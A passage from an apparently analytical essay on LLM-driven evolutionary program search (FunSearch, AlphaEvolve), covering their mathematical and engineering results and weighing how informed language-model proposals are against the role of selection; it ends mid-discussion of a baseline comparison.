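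The bin packing results are weaker evidence about hard goals than the cap set results. First fit and best fit are popular but crude rules. Earlier researchers had already used genetic programming to evolve rules that matched them, and rules with some memory of past items that beat best fit. Zhai and colleagues approximately matched FunSearch's results on the OR tests with only about 100 calls to a language model.

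### How reliable the search was

The chance of success varied greatly between problems. Every run on bin packing beat the standard rules. Every run on admissible sets improved the capacity bound, and 60% of those that aimed for a full I(12,7) found one. Only four of 140 runs found the 512-point set. At that rate, a team that stopped after 24 runs would have had about an even chance of missing it.

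X-evolve seems to have made the search much easier. The model marks parts of its program as adjustable and lists alternatives for each, and a conventional search then tries the combinations, so one call to the model can yield a huge number of programs. X-evolve reached 512 in three of five runs. However, Zhai and colleagues also gave the model a hint that the score depends on relationships between certain digits, including those at matching positions from the two ends. FunSearch's winning program had depended on this same feature. They write that the hint "greatly helps", so the improvement from 3% of runs to 60% doesn't measure the effect of the new method alone.

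### Why search for programs?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute FunSearch's success partly to the variety of the model's proposals, which let selection accumulate small improvements, and partly to the form of the candidates. They found that the exact choice of model made little difference as long as it had been trained on enough code, which fits their modest view of the model. This suggests that general programming skill mattered more than knowledge of cap sets, but it doesn't show that the model had little skill, because any such model has learned a lot about what sensible code looks like.

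The other part of their explanation is that the programs are short. The set behind the 2.2202 bound has more than 200,000 strings, but the program that generates it is a few lines long. A search that altered the strings directly would have had to get nearly all of them right. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program that produces an object its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Regular objects, such as the Hoffman–Singleton graph, have low complexity, so a search through short programs is more likely to find them. FunSearch strengthened this bias by favouring short programs as parents, and so did the language model, since it learned from human code, which tends to be tidy.

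Searching for short programs assumes that good solutions are regular. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that it was not clear beforehand whether even the optimal cap sets had short descriptions. If no short program generates the best solution, searching this way would make it harder to find.

People can also learn more from a program than from a list. In a 2024 keynote, Romera-Paredes quoted the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author, who found the program "far conceptually richer than a mere list of vectors". Without readable code, the researchers might have missed the symmetry behind most of their progress on the capacity.

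### The records since 2023

FunSearch's 512-point cap set is still the largest known in eight dimensions, according to Holden's table of November 2026. Holden's constructions raised the record from 1,082 to 1,104 points in nine dimensions and from 5,504 to 5,744 in eleven. The nine-dimensional set has three layers, and the outer two are copies of FunSearch's set in different coordinates.

Zhai and colleagues raised the capacity record further in 2025, to 2.2203, using a larger admissible set, and noted that each increase in string length was bringing a smaller gain. In June 2026 Hametner and Tyrrell proved that no single cap set can give the best possible bound through simple joining, though their method would improve the record only in the 452nd decimal place. In *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu (2026) mentions a bound of 2.22175 announced by Naslund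 and proves one of 2.2292. The best upper bound is still about 2.755, so the true value is far from settled.

Lu's bound exceeds FunSearch's by 0.0090, about four times FunSearch's improvement on Tyrrell's. Earlier methods required the small building blocks to be free of lines. Lu achieved the gain by allowing lines inside the blocks and combining the blocks so that the finished set contains none. FunSearch could not have made this change in its search for admissible sets, because its evaluator and skeleton fixed the kind of object that every candidate program had to build.

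## AlphaEvolve: how it works and what it found

In FunSearch, people kept the whole program fixed except for one short function. AlphaEvolve lets them evolve much more of it. A user puts a marker before and after each part of a file that may evolve, and the rest of the file serves as the skeleton. The marked parts can run to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and can include several functions that depend on each other. The starting version must run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.

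### What changed from FunSearch

The language model usually writes its changes as search-and-replace blocks, because rewriting a long file for every small improvement would be slow. Each block contains an exact passage from the current program and its replacement. One reply can include several blocks, so the model can define a new setting in one place and use it in another.

AlphaEvolve's prompts contain far more than FunSearch's did. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the program being evolved trains a neural network to classify images. The prompt contains earlier programs with their scores, then the current program with its scores, and an instruction to suggest a new idea based on expert knowledge of machine learning. The sample reply begins with the observation that the network has only three blocks of layers and could be larger, followed by the edits that enlarge it. Users can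 also supply alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, and the system picks among them at random. The model can also write instructions for later prompts, which AlphaEvolve keeps in a separate archive and evolves alongside the programs.

The 2025 version used two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly supplied many candidates, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.

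AlphaEvolve can also use far more computing to test each candidate than FunSearch, whose evaluator had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from the model, it can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, spread over many machines. To avoid wasting that time on bad programs, users can arrange the tests in stages of increasing difficulty. A candidate reaches the next stage only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones.

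An evaluator can also return several scores, and a separate call to a language model can add a grade for something hard to compute, such as how simple the program is. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing for several scores often improved the one they cared about. They suggest this may be because programs that excel on different measures tend to work differently, so including them in a prompt leads to more varied proposals.

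The archive combines FunSearch's islands with an idea from the MAP-Elites algorithm. For example, programs could be sorted into a table whose rows are program lengths and whose columns are running times. Each cell holds only the best-scoring program of that length and speed, so a new program competes only with the one already in its cell. A short, fast program with a mediocre score can therefore survive alongside longer, slower ones that score higher, and later prompts can draw on both. FunSearch's clusters also protected variety, but they grouped programs by their scores on the test inputs.

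### Search mode and generalizer mode

FunSearch's candidates for the cap set problem built a set directly. AlphaEvolve can work that way too, but for most of the mathematical problems, its users chose what Georgiev and colleagues call *search mode*, in which each candidate is a search procedure. The evaluator gives the candidate a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and the best construction earlier candidates have found. The candidate then searches for a better one, and its score is that of the best construction it reaches.

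One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of constructions. AlphaEvolve samples thousands of programs from its model, where FunSearch sampled millions, but it may try many more mathematical objects because most of the search now happens when the candidate programs run.

The kind of program that scores well also changes during a run. At first the best construction is poor, and programs that make large, rough changes do well. Near the end, only programs that make fine adjustments can improve on it. The final construction often comes from a chain of specialised programs, and Novikov and colleagues think such chains would be hard to design by hand. The stages follow from a rule, written by people, that rewards whatever improves the current best construction, and no component of AlphaEvolve planned them.

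Search mode produces one object of one size. In *generalizer mode*, the candidate must solve the problem for any size, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. One success concerned *Kakeya sets* in a grid like the one for cap sets, but with *p* values along each axis, where *p* is a prime number. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For three dimensions, and primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

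¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

points. When *p* is 5, that is 53 of the grid's 125 points. The leading terms match the best earlier construction, and the gain is in the smaller terms. The evaluator had checked the construction only for particular primes. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, then proved the formula in general, and another Google system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that a computer could check.

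### Multiplying four-by-four matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For two-by-two matrices, the top right entry of the answer is *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. Two of its products are

*r*₁ = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) and *r*₂ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂.

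The sum of *r*₁ and *r*₂ is the top right entry, because the two terms in *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ cancel. Computing this entry directly also takes two multiplications, but the method reuses *r*₁ and *r*₂ in other entries.

The saving grows because the entries can themselves be matrices. A four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two arrangement of two-by-two blocks. Strassen's method multiplies blocks seven times, and each block product takes seven ordinary multiplications, so the total is 49 instead of the usual 64. The method needs extra additions, but for large matrices they matter much less than the multiplications.

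Every method of this kind is a list of products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and a third set of weights determines how much of the result goes into each entry of the answer. For four-by-four matrices, that is 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 weights per product. The products must together reproduce a fixed three-way table, called a *tensor*, whose 4,096 numbers record which pairs of entries contribute to each entry of the answer. The *rank* of the tensor is the smallest number of products that reproduces it exactly. Strassen's method shows that the rank is at most 49. Lowering that bound to 48 means finding 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights that satisfy 4,096 conditions, one for each number in the table.

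AlphaEvolve evolved a program that looks for the weights. People supplied the starting version, a standard gradient-based solver. It begins with random weights and measures how far the resulting products are from the target. It then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the changes and repeats. This calculation is one-step prediction, since the solver has information about each step before taking it. P3 is about the outer search through programs, but the candidates in that search already contained some foresight that people had put there.

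Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed much of the solver. The evolved version starts from smaller weights, adds random noise, part of which fades during the run, and penalises very large weights. It also penalises weights that are not close to whole or half numbers, and this second penalty grows stronger during the run. The second penalty matters because an approximate solution is not a valid method of multiplication. The evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number to make sure the result was exact. The researchers had also asked for near-whole numbers in the prompt, so the goal behind the second penalty was theirs.

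Comments in the evolved code give reasons for some of the changes. One reads like a prediction that smaller starting weights will encourage low-rank solutions. Such comments are weak evidence that foresight produced the changes, because a model trained on commented code can write a plausible reason for almost any edit.

The evaluator ran each solver from many random starts and recorded the lowest rank it reached and the fraction of starts that reached it. Rank changes only in whole steps, so including the fraction lets the score reflect smaller improvements. If an edit raises the fraction of starts that reach rank 49 from three in ten to six in ten, the score improves even though the lowest rank stays the same, and selection can keep the edit.

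The final solver found a method with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes in all, including multiplying a three-by-four matrix by a four-by-seven one, which went from 66 multiplications to 63. For two three-by-three matrices, it only matched the existing record of 23, and nobody knew whether 23 was the minimum.

The 56-year record that AlphaEvolve broke was narrower than it sounds. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but people can't apply them recursively to larger matrices. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) describes methods that depend on the order of multiplication not mattering. The basic trick is

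(*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) = *a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₁*b*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + *b*₂*b*₁.

The middle two terms give *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ with a single multiplication, and the method can calculate the outer two once and reuse them. But this requires *b*₂*a*₂ to equal *a*₂*b*₂, which holds for numbers but generally not for blocks. An earlier AI system had also reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

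AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. This is a drawback because multiplying two complex numbers takes several ordinary multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed the need for complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They used the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's method to find a change of coordinates that turns it into an equivalent method with only rational weights. They also note that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve's. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a more accurate version of the rational method.

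Applied recursively, the 48-multiplication method has a running time that grows as about *n*^2.793 for *n*-by-*n* matrices, compared with *n*^2.807 for Strassen's method. The running times of some other known methods grow even more slowly.

A later theorem suggests why 49 was so hard to beat. Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, proved that any method with 48 products must discard at least nine of the 49 in Strassen's nested method. A hill climber starting from that method could therefore never get below 49 if it replaced at most eight products at a time and accepted only valid methods with fewer products. The evolved solver avoided this barrier because it moved through sets of products that were only approximately right, where the error could fall gradually. Agarwal also showed that going below 48 from a rational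 version of the new method would require replacing at least 13 products, but did not determine whether a method with fewer than 48 exists.

### The wider mathematical record

In the first set of more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known construction on about 5%. It matched the best known construction on 75%, and many of those problems probably have no better one. It started from simple or random constructions. However, the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries, and they also advised on how to set them up. The percentages therefore don't estimate how well the system would do on an arbitrary open problem.

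Gómez-Serrano and Tao then joined Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner for the study of 67 problems, which included some already solved. They reported every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it for several. The table gives some of the improvements.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | Aim |
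|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation problem | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | lower |
| Second autocorrelation problem | 0.88922 | 0.961 | higher |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | lower |
| Difference bases | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | lower |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | higher |

The autocorrelation problems concern the shapes that result from combining a function with shifted copies of itself. On the second problem, a quick AlphaEvolve run reached 0.8962. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues then let AlphaEvolve run longer, and it also arrived at gradient-based methods, reaching 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 flat steps. The best functions for these problems are too irregular to plot easily, so people were unlikely to guess them.

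A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to some *n*. The set 0, 1, 4, 6 does this for *n* = 6. A basis's score is the square of its size divided by *n*, which here is 16/6, or about 2.67. The old record used 128 numbers to cover everything up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat this record until the researchers gave it code for a known algebraic construction, the Singer difference sets.

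On another problem, AlphaEvolve needed only a much smaller hint. A *Nikodym set* is a set of grid points such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. For certain two-dimensional grids, AlphaEvolve's best sets were clearly larger than those in the literature. When the researchers ran it again and told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known size.

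In the *Kakeya needle problem*, the goal is to slide thin triangles that lean at different angles over each other so that together they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, where AlphaEvolve looks for a good arrangement of a fixed number of triangles, it beat a standard construction by the mathematician Keich within five to ten rounds of evolution, with no hints. In generalizer mode, where it looks for a pattern that works for any number of triangles, it did worse than Keich's construction for large numbers until researchers suggested that construction in the prompt as a starting point.

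Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. This qualifies P1. The goals were hard in that people had tried and failed to do better, but in many cases the difficulty may have been finding the right combination of standard ideas.

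### Google's own computers

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, where people could measure the gains in practice. In its data centres, a scheduler assigns each incoming job to a machine. Each job needs both processor capacity and memory, so this is a version of bin packing with two kinds of space. If a machine runs out of memory first, no other job can use its spare processor capacity.

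AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using and evolved a replacement that fits on one line. If a job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

A job that would take a tenth of the processor capacity scores −2.2 if it would also take a tenth of the memory, and −5.8 if it would take half of the memory. The last two terms penalise the imbalance, so the rule tends to avoid placements that would leave one resource stranded. Google evolved the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, tested it on recent data that the search had not used, and then deployed it. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

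A second project sped up a *kernel*, a low-level program that runs one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the tile size. The rule could change the kernel's speed but not its results. The researchers collected a set of matrix shapes, used half of them in the search, and kept the rest to test the rule. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had designed, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The work took days, whereas engineers had previously needed months.

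These results count as hard goals in a different sense from the mathematical records. Experts had already worked hard on the systems, and a small percentage improvement is worth a lot at Google's scale. However, nobody had shown that the old rules were close to the best possible.

### Since the first results

Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University in Finland, found the 592-sphere arrangement in 11 dimensions and also set kissing number records in dimensions 10 and 14, according to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*. AlphaEvolve raised the 11-dimensional record to 593. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports that EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents submit solutions and build on each other's work, has since raised it to 604. Georgiev and colleagues give a proved upper limit of 868, so there may be room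 for many more spheres.

In dimension 12, the open-source system described in *GigaEvo* (2025) matched the kissing-number record of 840 but could not beat it. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) notes that a human team later constructed an arrangement of 841 spheres. *GigaEvo* also reports slightly beating AlphaEvolve at packing circles, 2.636 to 2.635, but Novikov and colleagues give AlphaEvolve's figure as 2.6358, so most of that margin comes from rounding.

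Google has put AlphaEvolve to wider use. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that it had taken two days rather than months to find better rules for deciding what a computer keeps in its fast memory. In one of Google's databases, it cut the extra data written to storage by 20%.

Google Cloud offered the system to selected customers from December 2025 and to all customers from 9 July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain that the evaluator runs on the customer's side and sends back only scores. The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. Coolblue, an online retailer, cut the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5% in about 200 rounds. Its evaluator combined short-term and long-term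 errors and added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low, because these would leave the shop out of stock.

Google chose which customers to feature, so these cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. InfoQ (2026) also reports the view that such results depend heavily on carefully designed environments, although the language models get most of the attention.

Researchers at Old Dominion University, an AlphaEvolve customer, say that the system rediscovered a mortality formula from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". This claim is harder to accept, because even if the researchers kept the formula out of the prompt, Gemini was trained on an enormous body of text that very likely included it.

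## Variation: how much the language model knows before it proposes

If Gemini's training text included the mortality formula, then its proposal of that formula was not blind. The same objection applies to the first half of P3, the claim that variation uses no foresight. A language model is trained on a lot of code that people wrote to solve problems, and on their explanations of why the code works. When it edits a solver that keeps getting stuck, it can draw on thousands of solvers that people repaired, and its output often includes a reason the edit should help. We would credit a human programmer who worked this way with expertise. On this view, the systems succeed because an expert writes the candidates, and the evaluator only checks them.

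The stated reasons are the weakest part of this objection, because what a proposal does is better evidence than what the model writes about it. Lehman and colleagues found nonsense comments such as "acrylic of current (m)" in programs for robots that walked well. Newer models give fluent reasons, but these can also be wrong. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) used a system modelled on AlphaEvolve to improve programs for cosmology, including one that works out how matter was spread through the early universe. The best version of that program smoothed the data differently in different directions. In a report on the program, a language model explained this as a correction for distortions that galaxies' own motions cause in maps of the sky, but the simulated data contained no such distortions.

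### Five bugs in one edit

Lehman and colleagues tested bug fixing on a program that adds four bits (each 0 or 1) and returns the remainder after division by 2. They made versions with one to five bugs by misnaming the four variables in the sum one at a time, then changing the 2 to a 3. Each trial allowed a single edit. They compared the language model with random mutation from genetic programming, which could only swap elements of the program for others. This restriction helped random mutation, because every bug was a swapped element.

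Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased. If an edit has one chance in ten of fixing any given bug, and the fixes are independent, it has one chance in 100,000 of fixing all five. Random mutation failed in all 100,000 attempts with five bugs, which suggests a true success rate below about 3 in 100,000. The language model's success rate was about the same with four bugs as with one, and dropped only at the fifth. A programmer would see the four wrong names as a single mistake, and the model's edits corrected them together.

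This is clear evidence of sightedness, but in an easy case. The model received the message "Fixed bugs", and a comment in the program described what the function should return, neither of which random mutation could use. The function is also a textbook exercise, whereas nobody knew what a program for a 512-point cap set would look like.

### Do stronger models make better proposals?

If variation were blind, a more knowledgeable model would have little advantage beyond writing fewer broken programs. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, as blind variation would predict, but AlphaEvolve benefits from the strongest models available. Novikov and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve with only a small model, and it did worse on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers.

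The prompts may explain the difference. FunSearch's prompts contained so little information that even a model that had learned a lot of relevant mathematics was unlikely to use it. The FunSearch result therefore suggests that its variation was fairly blind, but the models may still have had useful knowledge to contribute.

On one of the autocorrelation problems, Georgiev and colleagues made 50 runs with a cheap model and 20 with a stronger one that cost about 15 times as much per unit of text read and 30 times as much per unit written. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and it beat the best published bound for a few dollars. A factor of two is modest if the search's success depended mainly on the model's expertise. But the gap tended to be wider on harder problems, and on Nikodym sets the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

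Runs that mixed in some calls to cheaper models sometimes beat runs that used only expensive ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model adds variety, even if its ideas are worse on average. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, found the opposite. They ran 15 models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, then had a weaker model write some of the proposals. On route planning and bin packing, the results got steadily worse as the weaker model's share grew.

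"Weaker" meant different things in the two studies. Georgiev and colleagues' models differed in price and general ability. Zhang and colleagues paired models that solved the task about equally well without search but differed in how often they improved on the candidates they saw. A cheap model can be good at improving candidates. In the cosmology runs, 27.9% of the larger models' edits improved on the program they started from, compared with 26.3% of the smaller models' edits. The best program in each of the four runs came from a larger model, but larger models made two thirds of the edits, so they would have produced all four about a fifth of the time even if size made no difference.

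### How often a proposal helps

In the four cosmology runs, a little over a quarter of the 2,126 edits produced a program that beat its parent, with rates ranging from 13.4% to 30.4% across runs. Programs that didn't run are counted as failures to improve. An overall rate this high is unusual for code, since most random changes to a program break it.

A high success rate doesn't always indicate knowledge. On a smooth slope, a tiny random change to a number raises the score about half the time, so cautious edits can succeed often without much insight. Li and colleagues' system also tuned each new program's numbers before scoring it. If an edit adds a useless term, the tuner can shrink that term almost to nothing, and the program may still score slightly higher than its parent.

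Even so, the rate is useful for comparing models under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that it predicted a model's final score better than the model's unaided performance on the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B did about equally well at first on a 60-city route, but only Gemini kept improving. Part of this link is nearly automatic, because runs that improve more often tend to end with higher scores. The finding still suggests that improving a candidate is partly a separate skill from solving the task outright.

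A language model's proposals can also be far from random without being aimed at a goal. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models edit small programs 300 times in a row, with no score or goal, and kept every valid edit. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the edits returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the remaining variety was in details, such as turning left instead of right. Random mutation did not settle into this kind of repetition. The models' biases limited what they proposed, much as a half-wing limits the forms that can evolve from it, but without a task those biases could not favour edits that would work.

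When there is a task, the habits help most if the program lacks something well known. In *OptiArena*, Peng and Wang (2026) gave twelve models five edits each to improve game-playing programs. Of the 60 final versions that began as deliberately weak programs, 24 included a known algorithm that the starting program lacked, and another 30 had extra rules of thumb.

From competent starting programs, 47 of the 60 runs ended with the original program, eight with a better one and five with a worse one. The scoring partly explains why so many ended with the original. In Othello and Hex, which account for 24 of the 47, the opponents were so strong that no model's win rate changed. But even on the other three games, only eight of the 36 runs ended in an improvement. Four of the five harmful edits inserted a known algorithm, and learned habits fail in the same way when a new case only resembles the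 old ones.

### Picking the winner before running it

Asking a model which of two finished programs will score higher tests the proposer's advance knowledge, Simonton's *v*, more directly than a log of proposals and scores can. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, using 18,438 pairs of machine-learning programs written for 26 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode chose correctly 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time. The researchers also varied the information the models were given.

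| Basis for the choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Always choosing the more complex program | 50.8% |
| Model reads the task and both programs | 56.7% |
| The same, plus an irrelevant data report | 56.8% |
| The same, plus a report on the task's own data | 61.3% |
| Running both programs on validation data | 72.2% |

Trial runs gave the right answer only 72.2% of the time because the final scores came from separate test data. The best predictions therefore beat guessing by about half as much as trial runs did. They were less impressive with more candidates. The model picked the best of five programs 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

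Weak predictions can still save many trials. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that writes ten candidates, uses predictions to choose one, and runs only that one. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best performance in a sixth of the time a similar agent without predictions needed. This also suggests that the predicting model used information that had not already shaped the candidates, since otherwise choosing among them would have helped little.

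In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), newer models saw the first fifth of two neural-network training runs and judged which would end with the lower error. Excluding pairs that differed in learning rate (the size of each training step), Claude Opus 5 was right on 93.5% of 39 pairs and GPT-5.6 Sol on 72.2% of a different set of 69. These were not pure predictions, because the models had seen part of each run. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain over a simple baseline came only from pairs that differed in a code change, where always betting against the changed run also worked, so the gain may reflect a fixed habit rather than knowledge of the particular change.

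These results show that current models' proposals are clearly better informed than blind variation but well short of reliable expertise. FunSearch's proposals were probably much closer to blind than AlphaEvolve's, because it used a modest model and sparse prompts.

### Inherited hindsight

A defender of P3 can accept these results and reply that training supplies only hindsight. The model has a record of what worked on old problems, but no information about the new one until the evaluator returns a score. Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026) take the related view, in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, that prior knowledge may be insufficient for genuinely novel problems, which require finding out what is useful by trial and error.

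The reply is that all foresight is of this kind. A taxi driver, for example, learns the city by taking wrong turns. If inherited knowledge doesn't count as foresight, then human inventors have no foresight either, and P3 becomes true of almost everyone.

The rejoinder is right about the word "foresight", which as defined earlier includes learned habit. But the reply also raises the testable question of how well knowledge from old problems carries over to a new one. In Zheng and colleagues' results, an irrelevant data report added almost nothing to the model's accuracy, while the right one added 4.6 percentage points. That difference is small, but a fixed preference for certain kinds of program would not produce it, so it shows foresight about the particular problem. However, the tasks came from public competitions, so the models' training text may have included discussions of the winning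 solutions.

Peng and Wang tested whether the models' success depended on familiar names by disguising the games in the prompts and code without changing the rules. On average, the models did no worse, so they were not just matching a word like "Othello" to a remembered program. They may still have recognised the games from their rules.

In other cases, the model's knowledge carried over poorly. Lehman and colleagues trained a model on evolved walking robots labelled with their scores, then asked it to predict the scores of robots descended from an unfamiliar starting design. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. That model was tiny by current standards, but stronger ones can also fail to use what they have probably learned. Li and colleagues' longest run went through 1,165 rounds of editing without producing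 a well-known iterative method for the same task. Its final program scored 0.924, compared with 0.933 for the known method.

Leleu and colleagues built a system that makes up for the language model's missing knowledge during the search. It labels each program with the ideas used in it and favours parents whose ideas are more common among high scorers than among low scorers. It beat simpler ways of choosing parents on several mathematical problems, mostly by learning which ideas to avoid. It would have helped much less if the model had already known which ideas would fail.

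The examples in the prompt also give the model knowledge about the new problem. In *DeltaEvolve*, Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026) hid the scores of earlier programs from the model, and the results on five tasks barely changed. When they instead showed it randomly chosen earlier programs with their scores, the results fell sharply. On one optimisation task, the best score was 2.64 with the standard prompts, 2.58 with the scores hidden and 1.43 with random examples. A good proposal late in a run may therefore depend as much on the programs that selection put in the prompt as on anything the model learned in training.

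### One edit or a plan

The evidence so far concerns one proposal at a time. A model planning over many edits would choose the first edit to prepare for the fifth, and could accept a lower score in the meantime. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve give the model little opportunity to do this, because the system chooses the parent programs for each new prompt and the model may not get to continue what it started. The model could leave its plan in a code comment, but a later call would see it only if the system picked that program again. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, about 30% of the lines that edits added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier, which gives little sign of a steady plan.

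However, a well-informed edit can partly substitute for a plan. Suppose the evaluator for Lehman and colleagues' buggy program had awarded a point only for a fully correct function. A hill climber that fixed one name at a time would not have improved its score until the last repair. The language model could make all the repairs in one edit, so the intermediate versions wouldn't have had to score well. The more a proposer can get right in one edit, the fewer low-scoring versions the search has to pass through.

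The best models in Zhang and colleagues' study, though, made frequent small improvements rather than large edits. Bigger changes tended to go with worse results, mainly because they were less likely to improve on the parent. We would expect this pattern from learned habit and one-step prediction, without lookahead. P3 as written is therefore false of AlphaEvolve, but this evidence doesn't refute P3's claim that there is no lookahead across successive edits.

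Other systems add such lookahead. *MLE-World* (2026) describes one that uses a learned model to predict what a machine-learning program will output. In one mode, a language model writes a program and revises it several times, each time in response to the predicted output, before the system chooses a version. The system can explore a sequence of edits without running any of the programs, but errors in the predicted outputs can send the whole sequence in the wrong direction.

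## Selection: evolutionary search compared with independent sampling

If a language model's proposals are already well informed, selection may contribute little, which would undermine P2, the premise that these systems reached their goals by variation and selection. One way to test this is to compare evolutionary search with *independent sampling*, which draws many programs from the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the best.

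Independent sampling also uses the evaluator to pick the best sample, but it doesn't accumulate progress by using one success as the starting point for the next attempt. P2 is interesting only if this accumulation matters.

### A simple model

Suppose a good program needs *n* separate improvements, and an attempt has probability *p* of making any particular one. Independent sampling has to make all of them in a single attempt, which happens with probability *p*ⁿ, so it needs about 1/*p*ⁿ attempts. Evolutionary search can make the improvements one at a time, as long as each one raises the score. That takes about 1/*p* attempts per improvement, or *n*/*p* in total.

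With five improvements and a one-in-ten chance of each, independent sampling needs about 100,000 draws, because the odds for a single draw are the same as in the five-bug example. Evolutionary search needs about 50 attempts. If the chance of each improvement is nine in ten, independent sampling needs fewer than two draws and evolutionary search needs between five and six attempts.

An evolutionary attempt also takes more compute than an independent sample, because its prompt contains earlier programs that the model has to read. If it takes six times as much, which is about the ratio in the measurements below, independent sampling needs less compute to make five improvements when *p* exceeds about 0.43, and to make ten when *p* exceeds about 0.63. At that ratio, independent sampling always needs less compute to make a single improvement.

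The model is crude, because real improvements depend on each other and scores don't always rise at every step. But it explains how competent researchers could run the same comparison and get opposite results.

### Taking accumulation away

In the best-known test, Novikov and colleagues had the model edit AlphaEvolve's original starting program every time, a version they call "no evolution". This version did clearly worse than the full system on two tasks, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, with three runs of each version. However, they published the results as curves without a table of scores, and two tasks are few for a system that people have applied to more than a hundred.

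The result matches the simple model's prediction for matrix multiplication. The solver that found the 48-multiplication method was 15 mutations away from its starting version, and reaching it in a single edit would have required making most of those changes at once.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar test with an open-source system and a smaller model. One task was to pack 32 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The full system beat AlphaEvolve's result, but independent sampling and a simpler form of evolution did not. With 26 circles, the simpler form needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system.

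Both tests come from teams that had built an evolutionary system and so had less reason to get the most out of independent sampling. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, set out to give it a fair chance. They spent $20 on each of three methods for each of nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve. The first method was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, which they ran with help from one of its makers. The second was independent sampling. The third, which they call sequential conditioned sampling, generates 20 programs, shows the model three that ran without errors, and asks for 20 more. It picks the three at random, regardless of score, so it builds on earlier programs without selecting the better ones. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same sparse prompts.

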